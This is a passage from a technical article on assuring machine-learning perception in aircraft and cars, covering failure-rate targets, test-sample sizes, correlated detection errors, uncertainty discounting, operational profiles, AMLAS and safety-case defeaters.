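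Pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, and the warning is there in case they are distracted. The safety assessment therefore rates a failed warning as "minor", meaning it slightly reduces safety margins. US guidance for small aircraft allows a minor failure about once in 1,000 flight hours.

Engineers use a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes, to divide such an allowance among the parts of a system. An earlier assessment of the same system allowed 4 failures in 10,000 flights from signs that the learned component misses. An aircraft is assumed to meet two no-entry signs on an average flight, so halving this figure gives a target of at most 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations, each with one sign.

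Aircraft fault trees normally contain hardware failures but no software errors, because aviation rules avoid giving software a failure probability. Pai includes the network's missed signs in the tree anyway, arguing that a frozen network does have a failure probability once the frequencies of its inputs are known. Pai also corrects the earlier assessment, which had treated a missing warning as a loss of the whole warning function, even though a warning can be missing while all the equipment works.

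### Twelve images and six detections

In the example, the pilots have 3 seconds to react, during which an aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers about 46 m. It then needs another 20 m to stop. The network has to recognise the sign from at most 85 m away, which leaves it about 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, to do so.

The network examines 12 images in this time. The component confirms the sign if at least 6 of them contain a detection, in any order, so it misses the sign when the network misses 7 or more. Suppose that each image has the same chance $p$ of a miss, whatever happens in the other images. The number of misses then follows the binomial distribution, and

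$$\Pr(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{\,i}\,(1-p)^{12-i}.$$

The factor $\binom{12}{i}$ counts the ways to choose which $i$ of the 12 images are misses, and the other factors give the probability of any one such arrangement. For $p = 0.1$ and exactly 7 misses, this gives $792 \times 0.1^7 \times 0.9^5$, or about 0.000047. Adding the terms for 8 to 12 misses brings the total to 0.00005, which is one sign in 20,000.

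| Images missed | Signs missed per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| 12.4% | 2.0 |
| 20% | 39 |

A miss rate of 0.124 therefore only just meets the target. Pai treats that rate as the limit and sets the requirement at 0.1, which leaves a margin.

If one detection were enough for confirmation, the network could miss 49% of the images and still meet the target, but the pilots would get many false warnings. Suppose the network wrongly detects a sign in 1% of images that have none. If the errors are independent, a one-detection rule would cause a false alarm in about 11% of 12-image groups, and the six-detection rule in about one group in a billion. Pai's calculation covers only scenes that contain a sign, and Pai accepts that leaving out false detections makes the requirements too optimistic.

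The result also depends on the formula. The earlier assessment used the Poisson distribution rather than the binomial and arrived at a permitted miss rate of 0.19, with five detections needed for confirmation. With those values, the binomial formula gives about 4 missed signs in 10,000, twice the target.

Pai also limits the share of misses within a group of 12 images to 0.187, which is the expected share plus one standard deviation. This allows at most two misses. Even a network that meets the 0.1 requirement would exceed this limit for about one sign in nine, nearly always without missing the sign. The limit would be more useful as an early warning than as a condition for approval.

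### The generalisation error and the size of the test

The limit of 0.124 applies to the network's true miss rate, which nobody can observe directly. This is its generalisation error, the expected loss on inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$ drawn from the real conditions of use:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\ell(f(x), y)\,].$$

The loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the share of wrong answers. For images that contain a no-entry sign, $R(f)$ is the chance that the network misses the sign.

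Testers can only estimate $R$ from the miss rate $\hat R$ in a sample of images. Pai requires a measured rate of at most 0.1, which leaves a gap of 0.024 below the limit in case the sample happens to be an easy one. A result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of being misled. For $\eta$ independent samples and a tolerance $\varepsilon$,

$$\Pr\big(|R - \hat R| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2\eta\varepsilon^2}.$$

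To keep that chance below $\delta$, the testers need

$$\eta \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

Pai sets $\delta$ at 0.001 and, as a safety margin, uses only half the gap, so $\varepsilon = 0.012$. The right-hand side comes to just over 26,392, so the test needs 26,393 images. Using the whole gap would cut this to about 6,600, because doubling the tolerance divides the sample by four.

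Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of the errors, which makes it pessimistic. Pai mentions the normal approximation as a less demanding alternative. It would require roughly 6,800 images at the same tolerance and $\delta$ if the true miss rate were near 0.1.

Both methods need independent samples that represent real use, and a video supplies far fewer of these than it has frames. At 12 images per sign, 26,393 images could come from only about 2,200 approaches, but 12 pictures of one sign taken within 1.2 seconds are nearly the same. Read strictly, the formula requires one image from each of 26,393 approaches, and even those would not be fully independent if the same few signs appeared repeatedly.

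### When the images fail together

The same resemblance between images makes the binomial formula unreliable. If a sign is faded or has the sun behind it, that affects all 12 images, and a frozen network tends to produce the same output for similar images. Suppose the network misses 10% of images because it misses every image of 10% of signs. Its miss rate per image is still 0.1, as required, but its miss rate per sign is also 0.1, which is 500 times the target.

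Other arrangements of the misses are worse. With a miss rate of 0.1, the network misses 1.2 images per sign on average. The component loses a sign when the network misses at least seven of its images, so if every sign with any misses had exactly seven, the component would lose $1.2/7$, or 17%, of the signs. It would lose none if no sign had more than six misses, so a per-image miss rate of 0.1 is compatible with losing anywhere from 0 to 17% of the signs.

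A small group of difficult signs is enough to make the component fail its target. Suppose the network never detects 1% of signs and misses 9.1% of the images of the others, with independent errors. The overall miss rate per image is again 0.1, but the component now misses about 100 signs in 10,000, which is 50 times the target. To meet the target, the network must have fewer than one sign in 5,000 that it never detects. A group that size adds only 0.0002 to the miss rate per image. The test with 26,393 images has a tolerance of 0.012, sixty times as large, so it could easily fail to reveal the group.

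Most of the apparent safety comes from combining the 12 answers. Under the binomial formula, which assumes that misses are independent, a target 1,000 times stricter would lower the permitted miss rate only from 0.124 to about 0.044. If the component missed either all 12 images or none, the permitted rate would have to fall by a factor of 1,000.

Real detectors probably fail in this way. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that the chance of detecting an object is correlated over time because it depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. It proposes that the tracking software, which follows objects from frame to frame, should estimate how detectable each object is. A sudden miss is then less likely for a car that the detector has found steadily for several frames than for one it has found only now and then.

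Pai concedes that the images are correlated and that the formula's condition is not met, but defends the formula by arguing that it is used only to set requirements, not to check whether the network meets them. Random errors fall between the best case, a network that always gets the sign right, and the worst, one that always gets it wrong. Pai therefore regards requirements based on random errors as a minimum, and argues that any network verified to do at least that well will meet the target. The verification must use realistic, correlated images and cover all ten of the paper's requirements, including the limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000.

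The argument about best and worst cases is not convincing, because a network can meet the per-image requirement and still lose far more signs than one with random errors. The verification rule is much better. If testers check the limit on whole signs using real image sequences, a network that loses 10% of the signs will fail whatever its per-image rate. The figure of 0.1 is then a useful goal for the developers, but it is not evidence of safety.

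Checking whole signs takes a lot of testing, though perhaps no more than the image test done strictly. Under the formula for an endurance run, the system must complete $\ln 20 / 0.0002$, or about 15,000, separate approaches without missing a sign for 95% confidence, and about 34,500 for 99.9%. The approaches must be independent, but the 12 images within each approach can be arbitrarily similar.

### From causes to failures

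Burton starts from the causes of errors. In this causal model, limits in the training data or the network's design cause an insufficiency, which leads to errors, and later processing may keep an error from becoming a failure. In the no-entry sign example, the network might miss the sign in some images because its training set had few faded signs. The six-detection rule should compensate for these misses, and it does when they are scattered, but not when there are twelve in a row.

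The acceptance criterion has the form

$$\Pr(G \mid A) \ge AC,$$

where $A$ and $G$ are the assumptions and guarantees of Burton's contract and $AC$ is the lowest acceptable probability. Burton doesn't expect anyone to establish this by testing alone and proposes combining four categories of evidence. Applied to the signs, they might look like this:

| Category | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Direct measurement of failures | The share of signs missed in test approaches |
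| Evaluation of insufficiencies | Whether the misses cluster on faded signs or in low sun |
| Measures during operation | The share of missed signs that a check against an airport map catches |
| Measures during design | More training images of faded signs, with tests of the effect |

Burton argues that engineers must show how well a protective measure works for each class of error. In the map check, for example, if the network missed 10% of signs altogether, the map would have to catch 499 out of every 500 of them for the system to meet its target. A map that was right about 99% of signs would fall far short. It would help even less if it was out of date in the same places where new signs confused the network.

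In Burton's pedestrian example, the system must detect every pedestrian within the critical range in any series of $N$ images, often enough and accurately enough to avoid a collision. But Burton leaves $N$ and the permitted errors open, and calls the final step from the evidence to the acceptance criterion a "leap of faith" that engineers should make as small as possible. Pai supplies the numbers that Burton's model lacks, but a developer would also need Burton's distinction between sporadic and consecutive errors, which is missing from Pai's formula.

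### Limits on patterns of errors

How missed detections are spread over time can matter more than how many there are. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes simulations of a car following another vehicle. Collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but further increases made no difference. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short enough.

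A safety requirement should therefore limit dangerous sequences of errors. A detector that works on single frames has no error rate for sequences, so *The missing link* (2021) proposes a "linking expression", a formula that bounds the probability of a dangerous sequence using the probabilities of errors in single frames. The formula may differ between conditions, since errors might cluster in fog but not in clear weather. Pai's binomial sum is in effect a linking expression for the case where errors don't cluster.

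The risk of a crash can depend heavily on whether a detector's misses are independent. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies this kind of safety case to a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracking software loses the vehicle after the detector misses it in 9 consecutive frames, and 5 more misses lead to a crash. If the detector missed one frame in ten independently, the chance that any given 14 frames were all misses would be one in 100 trillion. If it instead missed one vehicle in 1,000 in every frame, the car would crash once in 1,000 approaches.

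A method called MoSAFE derives limits on error patterns from the physics of a situation. Engineers start with a hazardous behaviour of the whole car, such as failing to brake when it should, and calculate how much of it would cause harm. In the main example, a car travelling at 15 m/s is meant to brake gently, at 1 m/s², and stop 5 m behind a stationary vehicle, but the braking is interrupted one or more times. In the model, the car speeds up again during the interruptions and can later brake at up to 8 m/s².

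| Total interruption | Worst possible result |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.97 s | No collision |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | Impact at up to 5.3 m/s (severity S0) |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | Impact at up to 7.8 m/s (S1) |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | Impact at up to 10.3 m/s (S2) |
| More than 3.57 s | Impact at more than 10.3 m/s (S3) |

One long interruption does more harm than several short ones with the same total, so the table holds for any combination of them.

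The engineers then work backwards from the brakes to the detector. The planning software stops braking whenever the tracking software reports no vehicle. The tracking software can bridge a few of the detector's misses and never adds its own, so a gap in braking can't last longer than the detector's misses. At ten frames a second, 1.97 seconds rounds down to 19 frames. Missed detections therefore can't cause a collision if the detector misses fewer than 19 of the 150 frames in the approach, whether or not the misses are consecutive. The requirement limits how often the detector may miss 19 or more frames in an approach.

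The detector is a neural network, so nobody can work backwards through it in the same way. Testers instead count how often the dangerous pattern occurs in recorded approaches, separately for different kinds of vehicle, road and weather. They don't have to assume the frames are independent, because they count whole patterns and any clustering is already in the data. They still need a great many approaches to show that a rare pattern is rare.

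MoSAFE's calculations also depend on the model of the car. MoSAFE tested that model by running real driving software in a detailed simulator and making the detector miss a block of consecutive frames at the worst possible moment. The model had predicted that up to 16 misses would be safe for that car. With 23 misses, none of 100 simulated runs ended in a collision. With 24 misses, 17 of 100 did, and with 27, all 100 did. The model was cautious, mainly because the simulated car accelerated less during the missed frames than the model assumed.

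The developers concluded that the car would be safe as long as the detector missed fewer than 24 of the 56 frames in an approach. This is a little bold, because no collisions in 100 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%, so 23 misses may not be entirely safe. A lower limit, closer to the predicted 16, would reduce performance somewhat but be better supported. The main example also leaves out errors in the estimated distance, which could make the car brake too late even if the detector never missed a frame.

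### Systems with no separate detector

All these calculations set a target for a component with a recognisable output, such as "sign" or "no sign". A driving system trained end to end may have no such component. One network, or several trained together, turns camera images into a planned path, and the parts exchange long lists of numbers with no agreed meaning. Engineers can't count missed pedestrians if no part of the system is required to report pedestrians. For this reason, MoSAFE isn't suitable for systems that consist mainly of neural networks. Additional software can sometimes extract objects from the internal numbers, but it recovers only part of the information the system uses.

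Vision-language-action models also take instructions in ordinary language as input. A passenger might tell the car to overtake or to reverse. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) develops a safety case for one of these models, SimLingo, which drives with a camera in the CARLA simulator and can comment on what it is doing.

Yu and colleagues' method, RAISE, starts with a hazard analysis of five functions of the whole system, including reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions. They consider how each function could fail in nine situations, such as changing lanes, making a U-turn or reversing, and rate the hazards for severity, likelihood and controllability. Unlike in an ordinary hazard analysis, they also list "safe events", in which the car correctly follows a harmless instruction.

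The safe events are needed because a car could avoid obeying dangerous instructions by refusing all instructions. RAISE therefore has two reusable patterns of argument, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and the other for accepting suitable ones. The system has to judge each instruction together with the scene, because "reverse" is harmless in an empty car park but dangerous when a child is behind the car.

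The top claim of the safety case is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. The claims under it are that SimLingo processes camera information properly, rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones, and the claims about instructions are then divided by driving situation. This organises the argument sensibly, but it does not replace Pai's calculation, because RAISE has no step that converts a hazard into a permitted error rate. The claim about camera information is the closest to a perception requirement, but it is hard to test separately when the system's outputs are driving actions and comments. A correct comment about a pedestrian doesn't prove that the same information controlled the steering.

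Developers could still derive a target for the system as a whole. Suppose that passengers give one dangerous instruction per 1,000 hours, that obeying one causes a crash half the time, and that the acceptable rate of such crashes is one per million hours. The car may then obey at most one dangerous instruction in 500. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would have to give the car about 1,500 varied dangerous instructions and see it refuse every one. Developers would need a separate limit on how often the car refuses safe instructions.

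They can't divide that target between seeing the child and understanding the word "reverse". If the car fails, they can't tell from the result which ability was lacking, and they can't make up for weak vision by demanding better planning. One way round this is to add a conventional safeguard, such as a rear sensor that prevents reversing towards an obstacle, because that part can have its own target. It would protect against only the hazards its designers had foreseen.

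The SimLingo safety case also applies only to a simulator in which other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. Yu and colleagues leave other driving models to future work, along with ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions. Targets could be hardest to set for these instructions, because someone must first decide how the car should have responded. A passenger who says "go" at a yellow light may mean "drive on now" or "go when you can", and the permitted error rate depends on which response counts as an error.

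## Measuring competence on test data

Developers usually measure a learned component's competence by running it on inputs with known answers and counting its mistakes. For a pedestrian detector, the inputs are pictures in which people have marked every pedestrian. The detector's recall is the share of those pedestrians that it finds.

A network with millions of coefficients can fit its training pictures almost perfectly and still do poorly on new ones, so developers set some pictures aside before training. These form the held-out test set, and the error rate on them is an estimate of the generalisation error.

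Developers can easily spoil the separation between training and test data by accident. If they split a driving video at random into training and test frames, most test frames will have a near copy in the training set, recorded a fraction of a second earlier. Splitting the data by journey or by town avoids this.

Using the same test set many times also makes its results less reliable. Suppose developers train 100 versions of a detector, each of which truly misses 1% of pedestrians, and test them all on pictures of the same 10,000 pedestrians. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the lowest measured miss rate will be about 0.75% by chance. Developers who pick that version and report its score will understate its miss rate by a quarter. They need to test that version on new pictures.

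### When a test score carries over to use

A score from a properly separated test set predicts performance in use if the labels are correct, the pictures represent the conditions of use, and the errors don't fall mainly in the most dangerous cases.

Wrong labels can raise or lower a score. The labels in the KITTI driving dataset are incomplete, and a detector trained on labels like these may learn to ignore the kind of half-hidden people the annotators missed. If the same annotators labelled the test set, the detector loses no points for those misses, while a better detector that finds the half-hidden people may lose points for false detections.

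To judge whether pictures represent the conditions of use, developers need a description of those conditions. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, give an example with seven headings: time of day, haze, road condition, sky, rain, reflections and shadows. Each has two to five possible values, which makes 960 combinations. Developers can settle for covering every pair of values, such as "night" with "icy road". There are 167 pairs, and each picture covers 21 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen pictures could cover them all.

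Complete coverage of the pairs is therefore a weak result. Test data can cover every pair with only one picture of an icy road at night and none of an icy road at night in the rain. Coverage also doesn't measure how often each condition occurs, and it can't reveal a condition missing from the list.

Errors that gather in a small group can disappear in the average, as in this made-up test:

| Group | In the test set | Found | Recall |
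|---|---|---|---|
| People on foot | 9,900 | 9,880 | 99.8% |
| Wheelchair users | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 9,900 | 99% |

The detector misses four out of five wheelchair users, but its overall recall is still 99%. If the developers improved it until it found every person on foot, its overall recall would rise to 99.2%, but wheelchair users would be no safer.

Separate results for each group would expose this, but only if somebody has labelled the group and collected enough examples. A detector that found all five wheelchair users in a test set might still have a true recall as low as 55% for that group. It takes about 150 examples without a miss to be 95% confident that recall in the group is at least 98%.

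Plain recall counts every miss the same, but the danger of a miss can also depend on where the person is. A detector that misses someone 60 m ahead will usually get more chances to find them before the car has to brake, whereas a miss at 10 m may leave no time.

### How doubts about the data lower the score

Suppose engineers calculate from the hazards that a detector needs 98% recall. The detector passes 39,800 test cases and fails 200, so its measured recall is 99.5%. Someone then rechecks 1,000 of the labels and finds three wrong. The engineers also aren't completely sure that the test pictures represent the roads where the car will drive. The label errors and this doubt make it unclear how much of the 1.5-point margin is left.

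Herd and Burton answer questions like this with subjective logic, a form of probability in which each estimate carries its own uncertainty. An opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to 1: belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$. With $r$ passes and $s$ failures,

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

Before any tests, the opinion is entirely uncertain. After two passed tests, belief and uncertainty are 0.5 each, and after 40,000 test cases the uncertainty is 0.00005. The usual single estimate splits the uncertainty evenly between success and failure, which gives $b+u/2$.

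Doubts about the evidence enter through a step called trust discounting. If $t$ is the belief that the evidence can be trusted, the new opinion is

$$b'=t\,b,\qquad d'=t\,d,\qquad u'=1-t\,(b+d).$$

The formula moves some of the belief and some of the disbelief into uncertainty. The assumption is that the test gives less information about the detector, not that the detector is worse than it looked.

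The label check found 997 labels right and three wrong, which gives a $t$ of 0.995. Representativeness can't be counted this way, so the engineers have to choose a number. Here they choose a belief of 0.99 and leave the other 0.01 as uncertainty.

| Evidence taken into account | Uncertainty | Estimated recall | Lower end of the 95% interval | Equivalent number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results alone | 0.00005 | 99.50% | 99.4% | 40,000 |
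| With the label check | 0.0050 | 99.25% | 98.2% | 395 |
| With doubt about representativeness | 0.0150 | 98.76% | 96.3% | 131 |

The last column shows the loss of confidence. An opinion with an uncertainty of 0.015 is only as certain as one based on about 131 tests with perfect labels and perfectly representative pictures. The estimate of 98.76% is still above the target, but 131 tests can't rule out a recall as low as 96.3%. If the requirement applies to the lower end of the interval, as it should when lives depend on the detector, the detector no longer passes.

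More testing of the same kind would hardly help. With 400,000 test cases and the same share of failures, the final estimate is still 98.76%. To bring the lower end of the interval back up to 98%, the engineers would have to raise their belief that the test data are representative to about 0.999. The estimate also depends on how accurate the labels are. If the check had found 180 wrong labels in 1,000, roughly the rate for pedestrians in KITTI, the estimate would have fallen to 90%.

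The label discount is somewhat cautious. At an error rate of three in 1,000, about 120 of the 40,000 labels are wrong. Even if all of them hid misses, the detector would have failed 320 times and its recall would be 99.2%, almost the same as the estimate of 99.25%.

The 0.99 figure for representativeness is much harder to defend, partly because it could mean two things. If it means 99% of real driving resembles the test pictures, the remaining 1% can lower recall by about one percentage point at most. If it means there is a 1% chance that the whole test is misleading, recall in use will probably be close to 99.5%, but it could be far lower.

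Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, use a different calculation that makes the meaning clearer. They treat the conditions behind a test as an assumption and ask separately what happens when it fails:

$$\Pr(\text{safe})=\Pr(A)\Pr(\text{safe}\mid A)+\Pr(\text{not }A)\Pr(\text{safe}\mid\text{not }A).$$

In their example, a network recognises construction signs so that a car on a motorway can hand control back to its driver. The assumption $A$ is that the camera works properly within its specified conditions. If the assumption fails, the car is supposed to notice and switch the function off. Suppose that the assumption holds 99% of the time, and that recall is 99.5% when it holds. If the switch-off works in 60% of the cases where the assumption fails, the overall figure is 99.1%. If it never works, the figure is 98.5%. The engineers can now test and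 improve the switch-off.

Trust discounting has other weaknesses. It always pulls the estimate towards 50%, even when the test pictures were harder than real driving and the detector will do better in use. Splitting the uncertainty evenly is also only a convention. If nine tenths of it counted as success, the final estimate in the example would be 99.4%.

The method can also count the same problem twice. Herd and Burton trained a network on German traffic signs, and it recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%. The small sample alone put the lower end of the 95% interval at 95.6%. They then lowered the figure to 94% to account for calibration, meaning how well the network's confidence matched its accuracy, and to 91% by also assuming that the data covered only 99% of the specified conditions.

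The discount for sample size is sound, but the one for calibration is doubtful. Herd and Burton argue that poor calibration can lead to wrong classifications, but those errors are already among the ten misses, which also partly determine the calibration score they used. They accept that experiments are still needed to check how well such intervals match the real statistical uncertainty. Until then, the intervals are best used to find which source of doubt reduces confidence most, and the exact percentages deserve less weight.

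*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) uses a four-level scale of uncertainty to explain why a larger test can't remove every doubt. The lowest level is randomness in the world itself. The second is statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as the sample grows. The third is doubt about whether the evidence is complete and relevant, where a subjective number may be useful. At the fourth, people don't know enough about how the system and its surroundings work to give any reliable number, so they have to rely on qualitative judgement. A new kind of vehicle that nobody has thought of belongs at the fourth level, and no choice of $t$ accounts for it properly.

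### Weighting errors by how often each input occurs

When engineers know how the test pictures differ from real driving, they can correct for the difference. They need an operational profile, a list of the kinds of input the system will receive and how often each will occur.

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define a network's generalisation error by the same sum that Pai uses for the probability of failure. They point out that this error equals the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, so a test result weighted this way is in a form industrial safety engineers already use.

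Nobody can test every possible input, so engineers divide the inputs into groups. If group $i$ makes up a share $O_i$ of real use and the network's error rate in that group is $\lambda_i$, then

$$\Pr(\text{failure})\approx\sum_i O_i\,\lambda_i.$$

Take a detector that works well by day and badly on rainy nights, and two cities with different weather:

| Conditions | Miss rate | Share of driving in city A | Share of driving in city B |
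|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.1% | 90% | 60% |
| Dry night | 1% | 9% | 30% |
| Rainy night | 8% | 1% | 10% |
| **All driving** | | **0.26%** | **1.16%** |

A test set with equal numbers of pictures from each condition would give a plain average miss rate of 3.0%, which is wrong for both cities. With the weights, the same test results can be used for either city. The detector meets a 98% recall target in both cities but finds only 92% of pedestrians on rainy nights, so each condition still needs its own limit alongside the weighted total.

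Developers can also use the weights to decide how to divide a fixed number of test pictures among the groups. The total is most precise when each group's share of the test is proportional to $O_i\sqrt{\lambda_i(1-\lambda_i)}$. For city A, about 7% of the pictures should show rainy nights, although these make up only 1% of the driving. A developer who also wants a precise figure for rainy nights alone will need more pictures of them.

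The calculation assumes that errors are spread evenly within each group, or at least that the test pictures sample the group fairly. Smaller groups make this more plausible, but their number quickly becomes unmanageable. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, and dividing the range of each in half would produce so many groups that their total would have more than 3,000 digits. Engineers therefore have to group pictures by weather, place or some compressed description, and the network may still respond quite differently to two pictures in the same group.

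The profile is also an estimate. If rainy nights make up 2% of driving in city A instead of 1%, the miss rate rises from 0.26% to 0.34%. Engineers can improve the profile with data from use, but before release they have to rely on weather records, traffic counts and recordings from other vehicles.

Bensalem and colleagues also divide the generalisation error by cause, which helps in deciding what to fix:

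- Estimation error is the gap between the trained network and the best network with the same design. Better training reduces it.
- Approximation error is the gap between the best network of that design and the best possible classifier. A different design reduces it.
- Bayes error is what remains even for the best possible classifier. It arises, for example, when two people label the same picture differently.

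More training can't remove Bayes error. If annotators disagree about 1% of the pictures because a blurred shape could be a person or a post, the developers need a better camera or a clearer definition of the task. Separating Bayes error from the rest of a classifier's error is hard in practice, because nobody has the best possible classifier to compare with.

Estimating an error rate departs from older practice. Bensalem and colleagues note that assessors of ordinary critical software can allow for the possibility that a program is perfect. They consider this unrealistic for a neural network because its failures are too easy to find.

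### How far scores fall outside the test set

A change in the data can matter far more than a 1% discount suggests. For example, *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* reports a 6.9-fold gap in measurement error between hospital and handheld ultrasound, which no number of additional hospital images would have revealed.

If the pedestrian detector's miss rate rose by the same factor, from 0.5% to 3.45%, its recall would drop to about 96.6% and it would fail the target. This only illustrates scale, because errors in millimetres and missed pedestrians are different things. Still, 96.6% is far below the estimate of 98.76% and only just above the lower end of the interval, which suggests that a value of $t$ that sounds cautious to engineers, such as 0.99, may not be cautious enough.

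A large drop in recall can be detected with fairly little new data. In a sample of 300 people, a detector with a recall of 99.5% would miss one or two, whereas one with a recall of 96.6% would miss about ten. A few hundred labelled pictures from the car's own camera, taken on the roads where it will drive, could therefore reveal a problem that 40,000 pictures from elsewhere had not. The pictures would have to come from many separate places and days, and there would be too few of them to show that a rare error is rare.

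Hospitals can do the same with their own records, as the Michigan team did with Epic's sepsis model. The drop the team found reflected both a different definition of sepsis and different patients. When a score falls in a new setting, someone has to find out whether the model, the inputs or the meaning of the labels has changed, because each needs a different remedy.

### AMLAS and the safety case for one component

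Test results, label checks and coverage counts can support a decision to use a system only if someone explains why they are enough for that particular use, usually in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. For example, the claim might be that a detector finds at least 98% of stop signs, the evidence a table of test results, and the argument that the test pictures represent the roads where the car will drive.

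Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree. The main claim is at the top, smaller claims branch out below it, and each branch ends in evidence. Assumptions and conditions of use appear beside the claims that depend on them.

A group at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building such a case for one learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out its six stages and applies them to a road-sign detector. The right-hand column below adds examples of questions a team might face.

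| Stage | Task | Question for a road-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety assurance scoping | Define the component's role, its surroundings and the hazards to which it could contribute | Can the car learn about a stop sign from anything other than the camera? |
| 2. Requirements | Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model, and show that the two are equivalent | What share of signs must the detector find, and from how far away? |
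| 3. Data management | Set and check requirements for the training, validation and test data | Are there enough pictures of dirty and half-hidden signs? |
| 4. Model learning | Create a model from the data and justify how | Why this network and this way of training it? |
| 5. Model verification | Test the model on inputs that were not in the training data | Does it meet the requirements in heavy rain? |
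| 6. Model deployment | Check that the component still meets the system's requirements once it is installed | Does it work with the car's own camera and computer? |

Each stage has a reusable pattern of argument that the team fills in with its own requirements and results. The team builds the safety case during development, so it can still change the product after a bad result. For instance, if verification shows that the detector fails in heavy rain, the team may go back to stage 2 to tighten the requirement and to stage 3 to collect more pictures taken in rain.

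Scoping comes first because the danger of an error depends on the rest of the car. Paterson and colleagues give several examples. A car that misses a stop sign may enter a junction at speed. A detector may also read a sign correctly but place it wrongly, so that a car on a motorway stops for a sign meant only for traffic on the exit. A third kind of error is confusing a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph sign. A single accuracy figure would combine these errors even though their consequences differ.

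The sixth stage of AMLAS covers problems that a test on the developers' own computers can miss, such as a different image-scaling step or a less precise chip. AMLAS therefore addresses both correct execution and competence in one argument, as well as organising test results.

AMLAS doesn't specify how well a component must perform or how many test images are enough, and a team can complete all six stages and still make a weak safety case. Paterson and colleagues report that AMLAS has been used in healthcare, cars and aerospace. These uses are good evidence that teams in different industries can follow the method, but they can't show that it made the components safer.

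The method is mainly for supervised models whose training finishes before they are used. Paterson and colleagues say they address conventional components such as image classifiers, not large language models. Lee and colleagues point out that an application may depend on another company's large language model, which can change without the application owner controlling or even knowing about it. The safety case would then contain test results for a model that the application no longer uses.

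### Confirmation bias and counter-arguments

The main objection to safety cases is that their authors set out to show that a system is safe. People who start from a conclusion tend to look for evidence for it and judge that evidence kindly, which psychologists call confirmation bias. The developer normally writes the safety case and also has a commercial reason to be biased, because it wants to release the product.

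In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, completed shortly before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the danger, and that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because the type had flown for more than 30 years.

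A team can make the same mistake in many ways when it tests a learned component. If it expects its detector to pass, it may blame a failure on a labelling error without rechecking the labels of the successes. It may also leave out pictures taken in rain because they are "not representative". Each choice can look reasonable on its own, but together they raise the score.

The usual reply is to build counter-arguments, known as defeaters, into the safety case. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it. For the claim that a detector has a recall of at least 98%, the defeaters might include these:

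- The annotators overlooked the same people as the detector.
- Neighbouring frames from one video are in both the training set and the test set.
- The test pictures come from a different camera.
- Most of the misses involve children.
- The developers chose this version because it did well on this test set.

The team then has to answer each defeater with evidence. For example, a second group of annotators can check the labels, and a breakdown by age can show whether the misses involve children. Any defeater the team can't answer stays in the safety case as an open doubt, where whoever approves the product can see it.

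Some methods turn the answers into a score. Herd and Burton describe one that reports how many defeaters the team has eliminated, such as three out of five. They warn that a score of three out of five doesn't mean 60% confidence. The score also gives every defeater the same weight, so a team could reach four out of five by eliminating the easy ones, without ruling out that the test set has no pictures taken at night.

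*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes a related approach that keeps the argument about safety separate from the argument about confidence. It identifies three places where a reader should demand reasons: the stated conditions, the evidence, and the step from the evidence to the claim. At each one, the team explains why it believes the assertion, lists the remaining doubts, and argues that they are too small to matter. In the pedestrian example, the team would have to write down why it chose 0.99 for representativeness.

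*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applies subjective logic to a whole safety case. It assigns an opinion, made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, to every claim, every piece of evidence and every step between them. A strong test result therefore adds little confidence to the main claim if the step connecting them is weak. A safety team can justify a step by raising and answering defeaters.

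The method also requires the team to decide whether two pieces of evidence are independent. Combining independent results reduces the uncertainty, but two tests on the same pictures don't provide twice the information. If the team treats them as independent by mistake, the calculated confidence will be too high, and the precise-looking result may make the mistake harder to notice.

Defeaters don't remove the bias completely, because the authors can choose objections they already know how to answer. They work better when people outside the project propose some of them and have access to the data. An outsider with the test pictures can look for missing conditions or pick out the failures and see what they have in common. Without the data, the outsider can only judge whether the argument sounds convincing, and a biased argument may sound very convincing.

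## Driving tests and other examinations of the whole system

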